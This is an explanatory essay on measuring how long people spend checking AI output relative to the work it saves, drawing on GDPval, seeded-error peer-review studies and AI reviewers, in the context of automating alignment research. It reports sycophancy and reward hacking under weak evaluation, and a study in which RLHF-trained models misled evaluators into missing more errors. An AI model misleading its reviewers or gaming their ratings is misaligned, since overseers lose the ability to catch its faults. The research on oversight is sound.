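# Measuring the cost of checking AI work against its usefulness as models improve

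## What is being measured, and why it matters for alignment research

The cost of checking AI work is the time and money people spend deciding whether an AI system's output is good enough to use. For example, a programmer reads a model's code before adding it to a product, and a radiologist compares a model's diagnosis with the scan. If checking takes ten minutes and the work would have taken a day, the model has saved most of a day. The model saves no time, even when its output is good, if checking takes longer than doing the work would have. Anyone measuring a model's usefulness therefore has to compare the cost of checking with that of the work the model replaces, and repeat the comparison for each new generation of models, because improvement can raise or lower the relative cost of checking. Better models make fewer mistakes on a given task, but people also give them larger tasks, and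 the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

### The plan to automate alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and some researchers want AI systems to do much of it. The main reason, which Carlsmith gives in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that AI labour may speed up the building of more capable systems, and if making those systems safe still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time. His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Leike), meaning AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks this is easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and would then help with the rest of the problem.

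In Carlsmith's account, an alignment MVP may still depend on human supervision. He uses a separate term, "hand-off", for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in the safety or quality of the research. Before that point, the AI systems could in principle keep working without waiting for human review, while humans evaluate the work as it appears and step in when they find a problem, but how well this works depends on how well humans can find problems.

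Evaluation also matters to the plan because developers use it to make AI systems good at the job. They can train directly on the reviewers' verdicts, or try things and keep what works. Where the verdicts are poor, Carlsmith expects work that plays to the reviewers' biases (sycophancy), gets good marks by cheating (reward hacking), or leaves the reviewers with no idea what to think. He also points out that a missed fault in research on making models more capable leads to a failed training run, after which the team can try again, while a missed fault in a safety case (the argument that a system will not behave catastrophically) may leave no second attempt.

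Reading the output is only part of checking. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, one can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by its authors' reputation and the peer review behind it. Reviewers of human work rely heavily on evidence about the process. Someone who knows that a colleague is trying to write correct code can look for innocent mistakes and ignore the possibility of deliberately hidden ones. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. Reviewers would then have to rely more on inspecting the output, and AI work could take more effort to check than human work of the same quality. Time spent studying the model itself also counts as checking time, although one study can help reviewers check thousands of outputs.

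How hard it is to check AI work depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental work and less so about conceptual work, where reviewers must rely mostly on their own reasoning. Conceptual work comes close to what the field calls a hard-to-supervise task, one that lacks clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

### The cost-to-value ratio

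Checking cost is the person-hours, or their price, that a reviewer spends before accepting or rejecting an output, plus any machine cost, such as running a second model to look for faults. Work saved is the number of expert hours that an accepted output replaces. A rejected output replaces none, so the expected saving depends on the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer judges good enough to use. Putting these together:

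cost-to-value ratio = checking hours ÷ (acceptance rate × expert hours replaced)

Above 1, checking costs more than the output is worth.

In an invented example, a model drafts analyses that would each take an expert 10 hours to write. A reviewer spends 2 hours on each draft and accepts half of them, so the ratio of review hours to hours of accepted work is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 0.4. A newer model gets the same assignments. Its drafts are better, and the reviewer accepts 80% of them, but the remaining faults are subtler, so each review takes 4 hours. The ratio rises to 4 ÷ (0.8 × 10), or 0.5.

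The newer model is worse by this measure, yet the expected net saving per draft has risen from 3 hours to 4. Which figure matters depends on whether reviewing time or drafts are scarce. With 100 hours of reviewing time and unlimited drafts, the older model yields 250 expert hours of accepted work and the newer one 200. If drafts are scarce and reviewers plentiful, the newer model is better. Alignment research would be short of reviewing time if AI labour were cheap and qualified researchers few, which is a reason to track the ratio there as well as the hours saved.

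The acceptance rate can also be zero. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers judged none of the designs useful. In ordinary use, all the time spent reading such proposals would be wasted.

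Reviewers often repair a draft rather than accept or reject it, and a simple accept-or-reject count leaves out these repairs. Researchers have to state whether they count repairs as part of the checking cost or subtract them from the work saved, because the choice changes the ratio.

### Why the ratio needs a standard of confidence

A reviewer can always save effort by checking less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two reviewers each check the same 100 drafts from the older model in the example, of which 60 are sound and 40 contain a serious fault.

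| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per draft | 2 | 0.25 |
| Sound drafts accepted | 48 | 60 |
| Faulty drafts accepted (missed errors) | 2 | 30 |
| Sound drafts rejected (false rejections) | 12 | 0 |
| Cost-to-value ratio | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The hurried reviewer looks more than ten times as efficient, but a third of the drafts that reviewer accepts are faulty. A missed error, also called a false acceptance, is a fault in an output that the reviewer accepts, and the ratio counts it as work saved. A false rejection, which is a sound output that the reviewer turns down, lowers the acceptance rate and so lowers the ratio. The formula on its own therefore favours careless reviewers over overly cautious ones. It becomes informative once someone sets a standard for the checking, for instance that no more than 4% of accepted drafts may be faulty, which the careful reviewer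 just meets.

The error rate depends on the denominator. The careful reviewer missed 2 of the 40 faulty drafts, so the reviewer's miss rate was 5%. Those 2 were among 50 accepted drafts, so someone using an accepted draft has a 4% risk of getting a faulty one. This risk falls when the model improves, even if the reviewer gets no better. If 90 of the 100 drafts had been sound, under 8% of the drafts the hurried reviewer accepted would have been faulty, even with that reviewer still missing three in four faulty drafts.

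Filling in such a table requires ground truth, the correct verdict on each output, known independently of the reviewer under test. Researchers can get it by deliberately placing faults in an output, called seeded errors, and counting how many of them the reviewers find. They can also run a sandwiching experiment, in which people less skilled than a model at some task oversee the model, and experts more skilled than the model judge the result. A time-to-verify study, which records how long people take to check outputs, gives the numerator of the ratio, but without ground truth it cannot show how much confidence the checking justifies.

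### What to put on the capability axis

Tracking the ratio "as models improve" also requires a way to measure improvement. Release date is the easiest measure to use because nobody disputes it, but models can improve by different amounts in equal periods. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi summarizes METR's recent estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If checking costs are plotted by date, their trend could seem to change only because models had started improving faster.

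The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch fits a curve for each benchmark, infers from overlapping results which benchmarks are harder, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This allows comparison between models too far apart in capability for any single test to suit both. Epoch intends a 10-point gain to mean the same anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens the index to IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the distances between scores. If the objection is right, the index can still rank models and show whether the ratio rises with capability, but the amount it rises per point would mean little.

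METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), has more concrete units. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the predicted chance is 50%. It does not measure how long the model itself works.

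On 8 May 2026, METR added a warning to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The warning applies to the suite METR was using then, and its November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult, so METR does not seem to consider the problem solved.

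For the May suite, METR chose tasks whose success a program can evaluate, so a model's horizon may lengthen without providing any evidence about work that a person has to judge. The human times come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to a new hire or freelancer, and METR thinks these times probably overstate what an expert needs. Using them in the ratio as "expert hours replaced" will make AI work look more valuable than it is to a team that knows its own project.

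### Two economic models of checking

Economists and computer scientists have already built theories of how the ratio should move. They are best read as hypotheses. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In their simplified version the cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power (with reusable knowledge folded in), so it falls towards zero as computing grows. The cost to verify is

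wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

where feedback delay is the time until the truth about an outcome comes out, milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. Computing power does not appear in this expression. When verification costs more than the budget for it, which the model ties to the value of the task, people can cheaply produce work that they cannot afford to check. That is close to a cost-to-value ratio above 1.

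In the model by Catalini and colleagues, the gap between what machines can do and what people can verify widens because of an assumption about where computing power enters, and that assumption needs testing. They do allow verification to get cheaper, through tools that shorten the delay in detecting errors or extend human experience. But they also expect automation to raise the cost by removing the routine work through which people gain experience. Having AI check AI lowers the measured cost, but they argue that it creates false confidence because the two systems miss the same errors. Comparing the results with ground truth could settle that last claim, since missed errors should rise as the measured cost falls if it is right. A study of review hours would test the rest only in part, because the model's cost covers the whole period in which an error can go undetected, even when the active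 checking is brief.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how hard to check the result. A worker who makes no effort finds no errors, and each further bit of effort finds fewer errors and is more of a burden. The worker weighs that burden against the benefit of catching faults, which is proportional to the AI's failure rate. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 90%, the payoff from a given amount of checking falls to two sevenths of what it was, and a worker who is poor at spotting faults may rationally stop checking. Review hours could therefore drop from one model generation to the next even though reaching a given level of confidence takes no less effort.

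The same paper applies its model to one clinician's record on 38 chest X-ray cases, with the diagnoses of ten radiologists as ground truth. The clinician's average time per case fell by about a third with the AI's output. Huang and colleagues' formulas attribute most of the remaining time to verification and estimate that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. These figures give a cost-to-value ratio of roughly 0.66, which looks like a saving, but the clinician got 15 cases fully correct with the AI, compared with 17 alone. The AI by itself got 14. Huang and colleagues say the exercise illustrates how to map data onto their model and does not validate it. The detection rate in particular depends on a single case, the difference between 14 and 15.

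## The case for counting hours

The main advantage of a time-to-verify study is that researchers only have to time the checking. Unlike Huang and colleagues' estimate of how many errors the clinician caught, it requires no ground truth, so researchers can run one even when nobody knows whether the work is correct. They can also use wage statistics to convert hours into money for most occupations. And because cost and value are both measured in hours, researchers can compare the cost-to-value ratio across occupations as well as model generations.

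Checking time also limits how much faster a model can make a worker, however good its output. Lijo (2026) states in *Counting the Bandages* that if a worker reviews every output, the speed-up cannot exceed the time the task takes unaided divided by the total time the worker spends specifying it, waiting for the output and checking it. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task unaided, even a model that never errs makes its user at most four times as fast. Someone who knows only the model's accuracy cannot work out this limit.

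The best-known attempt to include checking time in such a calculation comes from OpenAI. When the company announced its GDPval benchmark, it said that frontier models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. The speed figure compares the model's running time with the expert's working time. In *GDPval*, the paper behind the announcement, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) also calculated a speed-up of 1.12 times for GPT-5 when an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures.

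### What GDPval timed

GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which OpenAI chose from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The timings come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, that OpenAI released publicly. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable produced by a human expert. In one task, shown on a later *GDPval* conference poster, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii must turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a formatted procedure for handling reservations.

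Other experts in the same occupation graded the results. They received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and gave written reasons. The paper warns that graders may sometimes have recognised a model by its style. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each output.

The speed calculation uses four quantities:

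- H is the time an expert takes to do the task unaided, 404 minutes on average.
- R is the time an expert takes to review a model's output, 109 minutes on average.
- M is the time the model takes to produce the output, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- w is the model's win rate, the share of its outputs that graders prefer to the human deliverable.

The experts who wrote the tasks reported H themselves, and other experts in the occupation checked their figures. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated R from software that monitored the graders, averaging the time each expert took to grade a given question for the first time. At median wages for the occupations, the work costs $361 per task and the review costs $86.

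### From minutes to a speed-up

Suppose an expert tries the model once. The model runs for M minutes and the expert reviews the output for R minutes. With probability w the output is good enough and the job is finished. Otherwise the expert throws it away and does the whole task, which takes another H minutes. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, so

speed-up from one try = H ÷ (M + R + (1 − w)H)

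For GPT-5 the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and 404 ÷ 360 is 1.12.

The expert could also ask for another output after a failure, up to n times. A second attempt happens only if the first fails, with probability 1 − w, a third only if both fail, with probability (1 − w)², and so on. Each attempt costs M + R minutes. Adding up this series, and including the chance that all n attempts fail and the expert has to do the task after all, gives

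expected time with n tries = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) ÷ w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

If the expert never gives up, the last term is zero. Getting an acceptable output then takes 1 ÷ w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R) ÷ w.

The table gives the published results for four OpenAI models, with retries continuing until one succeeds. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the cost-to-value ratio, R ÷ (wH), calculated from the paper's averages with the win rate as the acceptance rate.

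| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Cost-to-value ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 2.16 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

An expert who tries GPT-4o first loses about an hour per task. The expert breaks even when the time saved on successful tries, wH, equals the M + R minutes that every try takes, so the break-even win rate is (M + R) ÷ H. Leaving out M, which is only a few minutes, this is 109 ÷ 404, or about 27%. The cost-to-value ratio equals 1 at the same win rate.

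The break-even point does not depend on how many times the expert is willing to try. Subtracting the expected time from H gives a saving of (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) × (H − (M + R) ÷ w), and n changes the size of this saving but not its sign. Retrying increases the saving from a model above the break-even point and the loss from one below it, which is why the same policy saves time with GPT-5 but more than doubles the expected time with GPT-4o.

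These results are the most persuasive argument for counting hours. Checking GPT-4o's outputs took more than twice as long as the work they replaced, while checking GPT-5's took about two thirds as long. A decision-maker can see from these figures which models are worth trying without interpreting a benchmark score.

### How much depends on one review time

The paper gives a single review time, 109 minutes, for all four models. The fall in the ratio from 2.16 to 0.69 therefore comes entirely from the win rate, and the table doesn't show whether better outputs take more or less time to check. GPT-5's win rate is 34% higher than o4-mini's. If its outputs also took 34% longer to review, about 146 minutes, the two models would have the same ratio. If review took 153 minutes, trying GPT-5 once would save no time.

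Review time may vary between models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 frequently promised a deliverable but didn't provide it, and a reviewer can spot a missing file in seconds. They also found that graders agreed with one another most about the less capable models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a human's. If close comparisons take longer, reviews should lengthen as models improve. But GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and many formatting faults are obvious at a glance. Data from the monitoring software may partly answer the question, but graders often had several deliverables in front of them, so it may be hard to determine how many minutes they spent on each model's output.

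Grading a comparison also differs from checking a draft before using it. The grader has to read a second deliverable and justify the ranking, which takes time an ordinary user would not spend. But the second deliverable is a competent answer to the same request, so it must make omissions easier to see. The grader also bears none of the consequences of a wrong verdict. It is therefore unclear whether 109 minutes overestimates or underestimates the time an ordinary user would spend checking.

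### What counts as an acceptable output

GDPval's graders judged whether a model's output was better than an expert's, but a user wants to know whether it is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues' follow-up on GPT-5 shows how much this difference matters. They had more experts review outputs that had lost to the human's. Most often, these experts found the output acceptable but weaker than the human's. In about 29% of ratings they called it unfit for use, including about 3% in which they called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23% they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version.

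That leaves about 48% of the losing outputs acceptable. If a user would accept all of these as well as the ones the second expert preferred, the acceptance rate rises from 39% to about 82% and the cost-to-value ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.33. These estimates are probably too generous, since a second look at the winning outputs would presumably have found some of them unacceptable. Still, changing the definition of "accepted" changes GPT-5's ratio by more than the difference between o4-mini's ratio and GPT-5's. A study that tracks the ratio across model generations has to choose one definition at the start and keep it.

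Lijo reaches a similar conclusion by asking how long a failed draft takes to repair. The formula adds a full 404 minutes for every failure, even if the expert could fix the draft in ten. If a repair can take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, Lijo finds that the one-try speed-up for GPT-5 could be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56. The published estimate is at the bottom of this range. The top is the limit set by review time, 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109), and does not depend on the quality of the model.

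Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that a reviewer accepts a faulty draft. Based on the figures above, about 2% of all GPT-5 outputs would be catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of such mistakes, which can be disproportionately high in some fields.

### How much confidence 109 minutes buys

Experts often disagreed about which deliverable was better. GDPval scores two experts' verdicts on the same output as 100% agreement if they match, 50% if only one is a tie, and 0% if one favors the model and the other the human. Experts averaged 71%. Two graders who each chose between the model and the human by coin toss would average 50%.

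Some of this is a matter of taste, since the graders also weighed style and layout. But a user who spends 109 minutes on a review gets one expert's opinion, and a second expert might well disagree. GDPval reduced the problem by having three experts grade each output. A user who did the same would spend 327 minutes on checking, over three quarters of the time the task takes, and the ratio for GPT-5 would be 2.08. The figure of 0.69 therefore reflects a fairly low standard of confidence.

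Machine checking would be much cheaper, but OpenAI's automated grader did slightly worse than a second expert, agreeing with human graders 66% of the time. It was less reliable on outputs from OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because it is built on GPT-5 and models tend to score their own work higher. OpenAI also says the grader cannot grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access.

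### How long the work would have taken

The denominator of the ratio is less certain than the numerator, because the reviews were timed, while the experts estimated from experience how long the work took. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates may be too high or too low. If the experts overstated their times by a third, the true average would be 303 minutes and the break-even win rate about 36%. GPT-5's ratio would be 0.92, and an expert who tried o3 would lose time.

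The paper's summary statistics for the same 220 tasks give a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes), well above the 404 minutes used in the speed calculation. If the calculation used 569 minutes, GPT-5's ratio would be 0.49.

Recording the work directly would remove much of this uncertainty. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office-software tasks, reports times for 20 recruited annotators who completed the tasks without a language model and had an incentive to be quick and careful. It averages the two shortest valid attempts at each task. This excludes people who worked slowly, but it also lowers the estimate of the work a model replaces, and so raises the cost-to-value ratio compared with using everyone's average. The annotators represent junior workers, while GDPval's times are for experienced workers, so ratios from the two benchmarks would not be comparable without an adjustment.

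Models in GDPval win most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks get longer, so multiplying the average win rate by the average task length overstates the work saved. For example, if a model won 60% of the time on a one-hour task and 20% of the time on a nine-hour task, the averages would be 40% and five hours, which suggests a saving of two hours per task. The actual saving would be 0.6 hours on the first task and 1.8 on the second, an average of 1.2. To avoid this error, researchers would have to calculate the saving for each task before averaging. This matters for GDPval because its tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours.

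### The replies from GDPval's authors

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their formulas in some ways understate how much time the models save. In the calculation with repeated tries, every attempt has the same chance of success and takes equally long to review. In practice, a professional would adjust the prompt after a failure and review faster as the task became familiar. This is plausible, especially because the 109-minute review time comes from each grader's first encounter with a question and must include time reading the request and the reference files. If second and later reviews took half as long, the speed-up for GPT-5 with repeated tries would rise from 1.39 to about 1.96.

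The reply barely applies to the one-try figure, which involves no second review of the same task. A professional who faces a different task each day has to read the background every time. Researchers would have to measure how much reviewers learn from one task to the next and, when comparing model generations, separate that learning from any effect of the newer model.

They also point out that human work normally gets reviewed too, by its author or a supervisor, and that they counted no time for this. If reviewing an expert's own deliverable also took 109 minutes, unaided work would take 513 minutes in total. Trying GPT-5 first would take about 426, including a review of the expert's work whenever the model fails, and the speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.20. In fields where someone already checks everything, checking AI work adds less time than the full review takes. The calculation also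 ignores the possibility that the human deliverable may be unusable.

### Newer win rates with an old review time

Win rates have risen a lot since the paper. The *GDPval* poster reports that the best model reached roughly 74%, counting wins and ties. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, the rates, which also count ties, are 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The win rates in the 2025 table probably count ties too, even though the paper defines a win as being rated better than the human deliverable. The table gives GPT-5 39.0%, close to the 38.8% that the news site CoinGeek reported for the model's wins and draws combined.

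The company Artificial Analysis (2026) tests still newer models on GDPval-AA v2, an adapted version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. These points are Elo ratings, which rank models by comparing them with one another, so they cannot replace w in the formulas.

Nobody appears to have published new review times for any of these results. Combining GPT-5.5's win rate with the old review time of 109 minutes gives a cost-to-value ratio of 0.32 and a one-try speed-up of about 2.4, before counting the time the model takes to run. Reviews would have to take about 237 minutes to cancel the improvement in the ratio since GPT-5. But unless reviews become shorter, further gains in the win rate can only lower the ratio to 0.27, which is what it would be for a model that always matched or beat the expert. Review made up 30% of the expected time with GPT-5 and would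 make up about 64% with GPT-5.5, so the result now depends mostly on a review time that OpenAI last measured on the outputs of older models.

Other recent work does not fill the gap. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan and Hatgis-Kessell, 2026) estimates time savings for every US occupation, but by simulation. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. It uses recorded times for experts doing the 220 GDPval tasks with and without AI. The assisted experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their times include prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. On average, with occupations weighted by their share of the economy, they took about 23% less time than unassisted experts, a speed-up of roughly 1.3. GDPval's one-try formula, with Opus 4.7's win-or-tie rate and a 109-minute review, predicts a speed-up of about 2.1.

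The two figures are not strictly comparable. Different people did the assisted and unassisted work, and the formula is not weighted by occupation. The assisted experts also seem to have produced better work, since an AI judge found that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, matched or beat their deliverables only about half as often as it matched or beat those of the unassisted experts. They may have spent some of the time they saved on improving the result. Checking and correcting these models' output may also take much longer than 109 minutes. Zeinali and colleagues report only the total time for assisted work, not the time spent on review, so we cannot tell these explanations apart from their results.

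## The case for counting missed errors

New review times for GPT-5.5's work would measure how long experts spend on it but not how many faults they miss. If a ten-minute review misses a serious fault, the harm that fault causes should be counted along with the ten minutes. Counting that harm can reverse the comparison between the two invented reviewers from the first section. If only sound drafts count as work saved, at 10 hours each, the hurried reviewer saves 575 hours on the 100 drafts after subtracting review time, compared with 280 for the careful reviewer. But the hurried reviewer also let through 28 more faulty drafts, so the careful reviewer is the better choice if each missed error does more than about 10.5 hours of further damage.

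The main argument for measuring the miss rate is that this calculation requires it. Where nobody can put a sensible price on the damage, as with a flawed safety case, a team can instead set the highest miss rate it will tolerate and find out how many hours of checking it takes to meet that limit.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Reviewers usually find more faults the longer they look, though they tend to find fewer with each extra hour. Plotting the share of faults found against time spent gives an accuracy curve. A time-to-verify study records only when reviewers chose to stop. To draw the whole curve, researchers need to assign time limits at random, because reviewers who set their own pace will probably spend longest on the most confusing outputs. That could make long reviews look less accurate than short ones.

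Suppose a reviewer never rejects a sound draft, and every 30 minutes of reading halves the miss rate, which is the share of faulty drafts the reviewer would still accept. The miss rate is then 50% after half an hour and 25% after an hour. Suppose also that at most 4% of accepted drafts may be faulty. If 40% of the older model's drafts are faulty, the miss rate has to fall to about 6%, which takes two hours. If only 20% of the newer model's drafts are faulty, the miss rate has to fall to about 17%, which would take 78 minutes if the faults were as easy to find. If they are subtler and each halving takes 46 minutes, the review takes two hours again. In this example, checking the newer model's drafts to the same standard takes less time only if the halving time rises by less than about 55%.

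Reviewers need two hours per draft to meet the standard with either model. A study that gave them only one hour would find that they missed 25% of the older model's faulty drafts and 41% of the newer model's, which would look like a clear deterioration.

A real curve may also flatten out. If reviewers cannot recognise some kinds of fault at all, extra time will not bring the miss rate down to the standard, and meeting it will require better tools or different reviewers.

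### How a seeded-error study works

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted faults in scientific papers to test AI systems that review them. Their design illustrates most of the steps.

1. Choose sound outputs. Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 in machine learning. Unaltered papers are rarely free of faults. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people confirmed 263 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. Researchers therefore have to vet the originals or examine any unexpected objection before calling it a false alarm.
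2. Insert faults of known type and severity. A language model edited each paper to produce three altered copies, generally with four errors apiece, and a program validated the edits. The 357 errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to percentages that added up to more than 100.
3. Blind the reviewers. They should not know which copies contain planted faults, or how many, and a person should see only one version of each output. A proposed blind test of safety researchers would need the same precaution.
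4. Count hits and false alarms. A hit requires the reviewer to identify the planted fault, since an objection to something else in the same paper proves nothing. Zubeldia and colleagues had three models from different companies judge the matches. They counted false alarms on a clean copy of each paper.
5. Separate skill from readiness to reject. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault.

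The last step uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks of this kind. It measures a reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones as

d′ = z(share of faulty outputs rejected) − z(share of sound outputs rejected)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who rejects 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.68. So does one who rejects 90% of faulty outputs and 34% of sound ones. The second reviewer misses half as many faults but is no better at telling the two kinds of output apart.

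If reviewers miss more of a newer model's faults than an older one's, d′ can show whether the faults are harder to see or whether reviewers trust the model more and reject fewer outputs overall. Calculating d′ requires sound outputs as controls, because reviewers reject some of those too, just as software maintainers reject some sound code written by people.

### How much journal reviewers miss

Medical journals ran experiments like this on human reviewers long before AI systems wrote papers. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Only some knew the authors' names, and only some had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and neither knowing the names nor signing made a significant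 difference to how many they found.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial of 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer was to receive three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. On average, the reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, or roughly 30%. According to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers without training spent about 109 minutes on a paper, which happens to be GDPval's average review time as well.

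However, reviewers can miss errors and still reject a bad paper. In an earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) said the papers were so poor that rejection was the most appropriate recommendation. Of the untrained reviewers, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found an average of only 2.13 major errors. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject it. The low detection rate therefore makes reviewers' verdicts look worse than they were. But when an output has just one serious fault, a reviewer has to find that fault to reach the right verdict.

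The trial also shows why clean controls, papers with no planted errors, matter. After a short training course, reviewers found about three major errors in the second paper, and 84% to 92% of them recommended rejecting it. Because every test paper contained planted errors, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better detection and how much from a greater readiness to criticise.

### More missed errors in the same time

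The clearest example of review time hiding a change in accuracy comes from an experiment on small models that are now obsolete. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly, usually with an automatic substitute for the human raters. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without being told which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers knew the correct verdicts from untimed human answers to the questions and a larger set of tests for the programs.

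| Task | Missed errors, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' correctness. On the programming task, the students' average time per program rose 3%, from 540 seconds before the training to 558 seconds after it. Anyone who recorded only time would have concluded that the burden of checking had hardly changed, even though the miss rate had risen by more than half. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests the students wrote.

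Later work casts doubt on the explanation for this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training software had cut the passages so short that the model usually could not have worked out the answer. The automatic judge that supplied the reward did not see the passage. Under those conditions, a model can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When they fixed these problems for the general reward and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, though they found that the software had also cut off about a third of that model's prompts.

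These criticisms undermine the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but not Wen and colleagues' finding that people can spend the same time on two sets of outputs and miss far more faults in one of them.

### Models as reviewers

In more recent studies, models do much of the reviewing. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, the best performer in astrophysics was their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with checking tools and found 71% of the planted errors. The best in machine learning was GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, which found 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 11% of the machine-learning errors when asked simply for a referee report, but 51% when given the detailed instructions.

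Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper. Repeated runs of the same model found no additional errors, but pooling every system's comments brought the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

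These rates are well above the *BMJ* reviewers' 30%, but the errors and fields were different, and neither study had people review the same papers. Even with a high detection rate, people still have to sort through the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find 71 errors, and the eleven systems that Litvak lists produced 3,641 between them. At one minute per comment, sorting all of them would take about six hours per paper. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were right.

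Other studies did check whether the flagged errors were real, and the results varied by subject. In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 83% of the AI checker's flags, although the checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, fewer than 10% of flags from most systems were judged false, but for the leading models' flags about mathematics, the figure was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

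Models may do worse on faults that nobody planted. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models at first endorsed incorrect proofs in economics papers and defended them with plausible arguments. Once a person pointed out the flaw, the models were very good at following the reasoning and doing the algebra. They made it easier to confirm a suspected fault, but a person still had to suspect it first.

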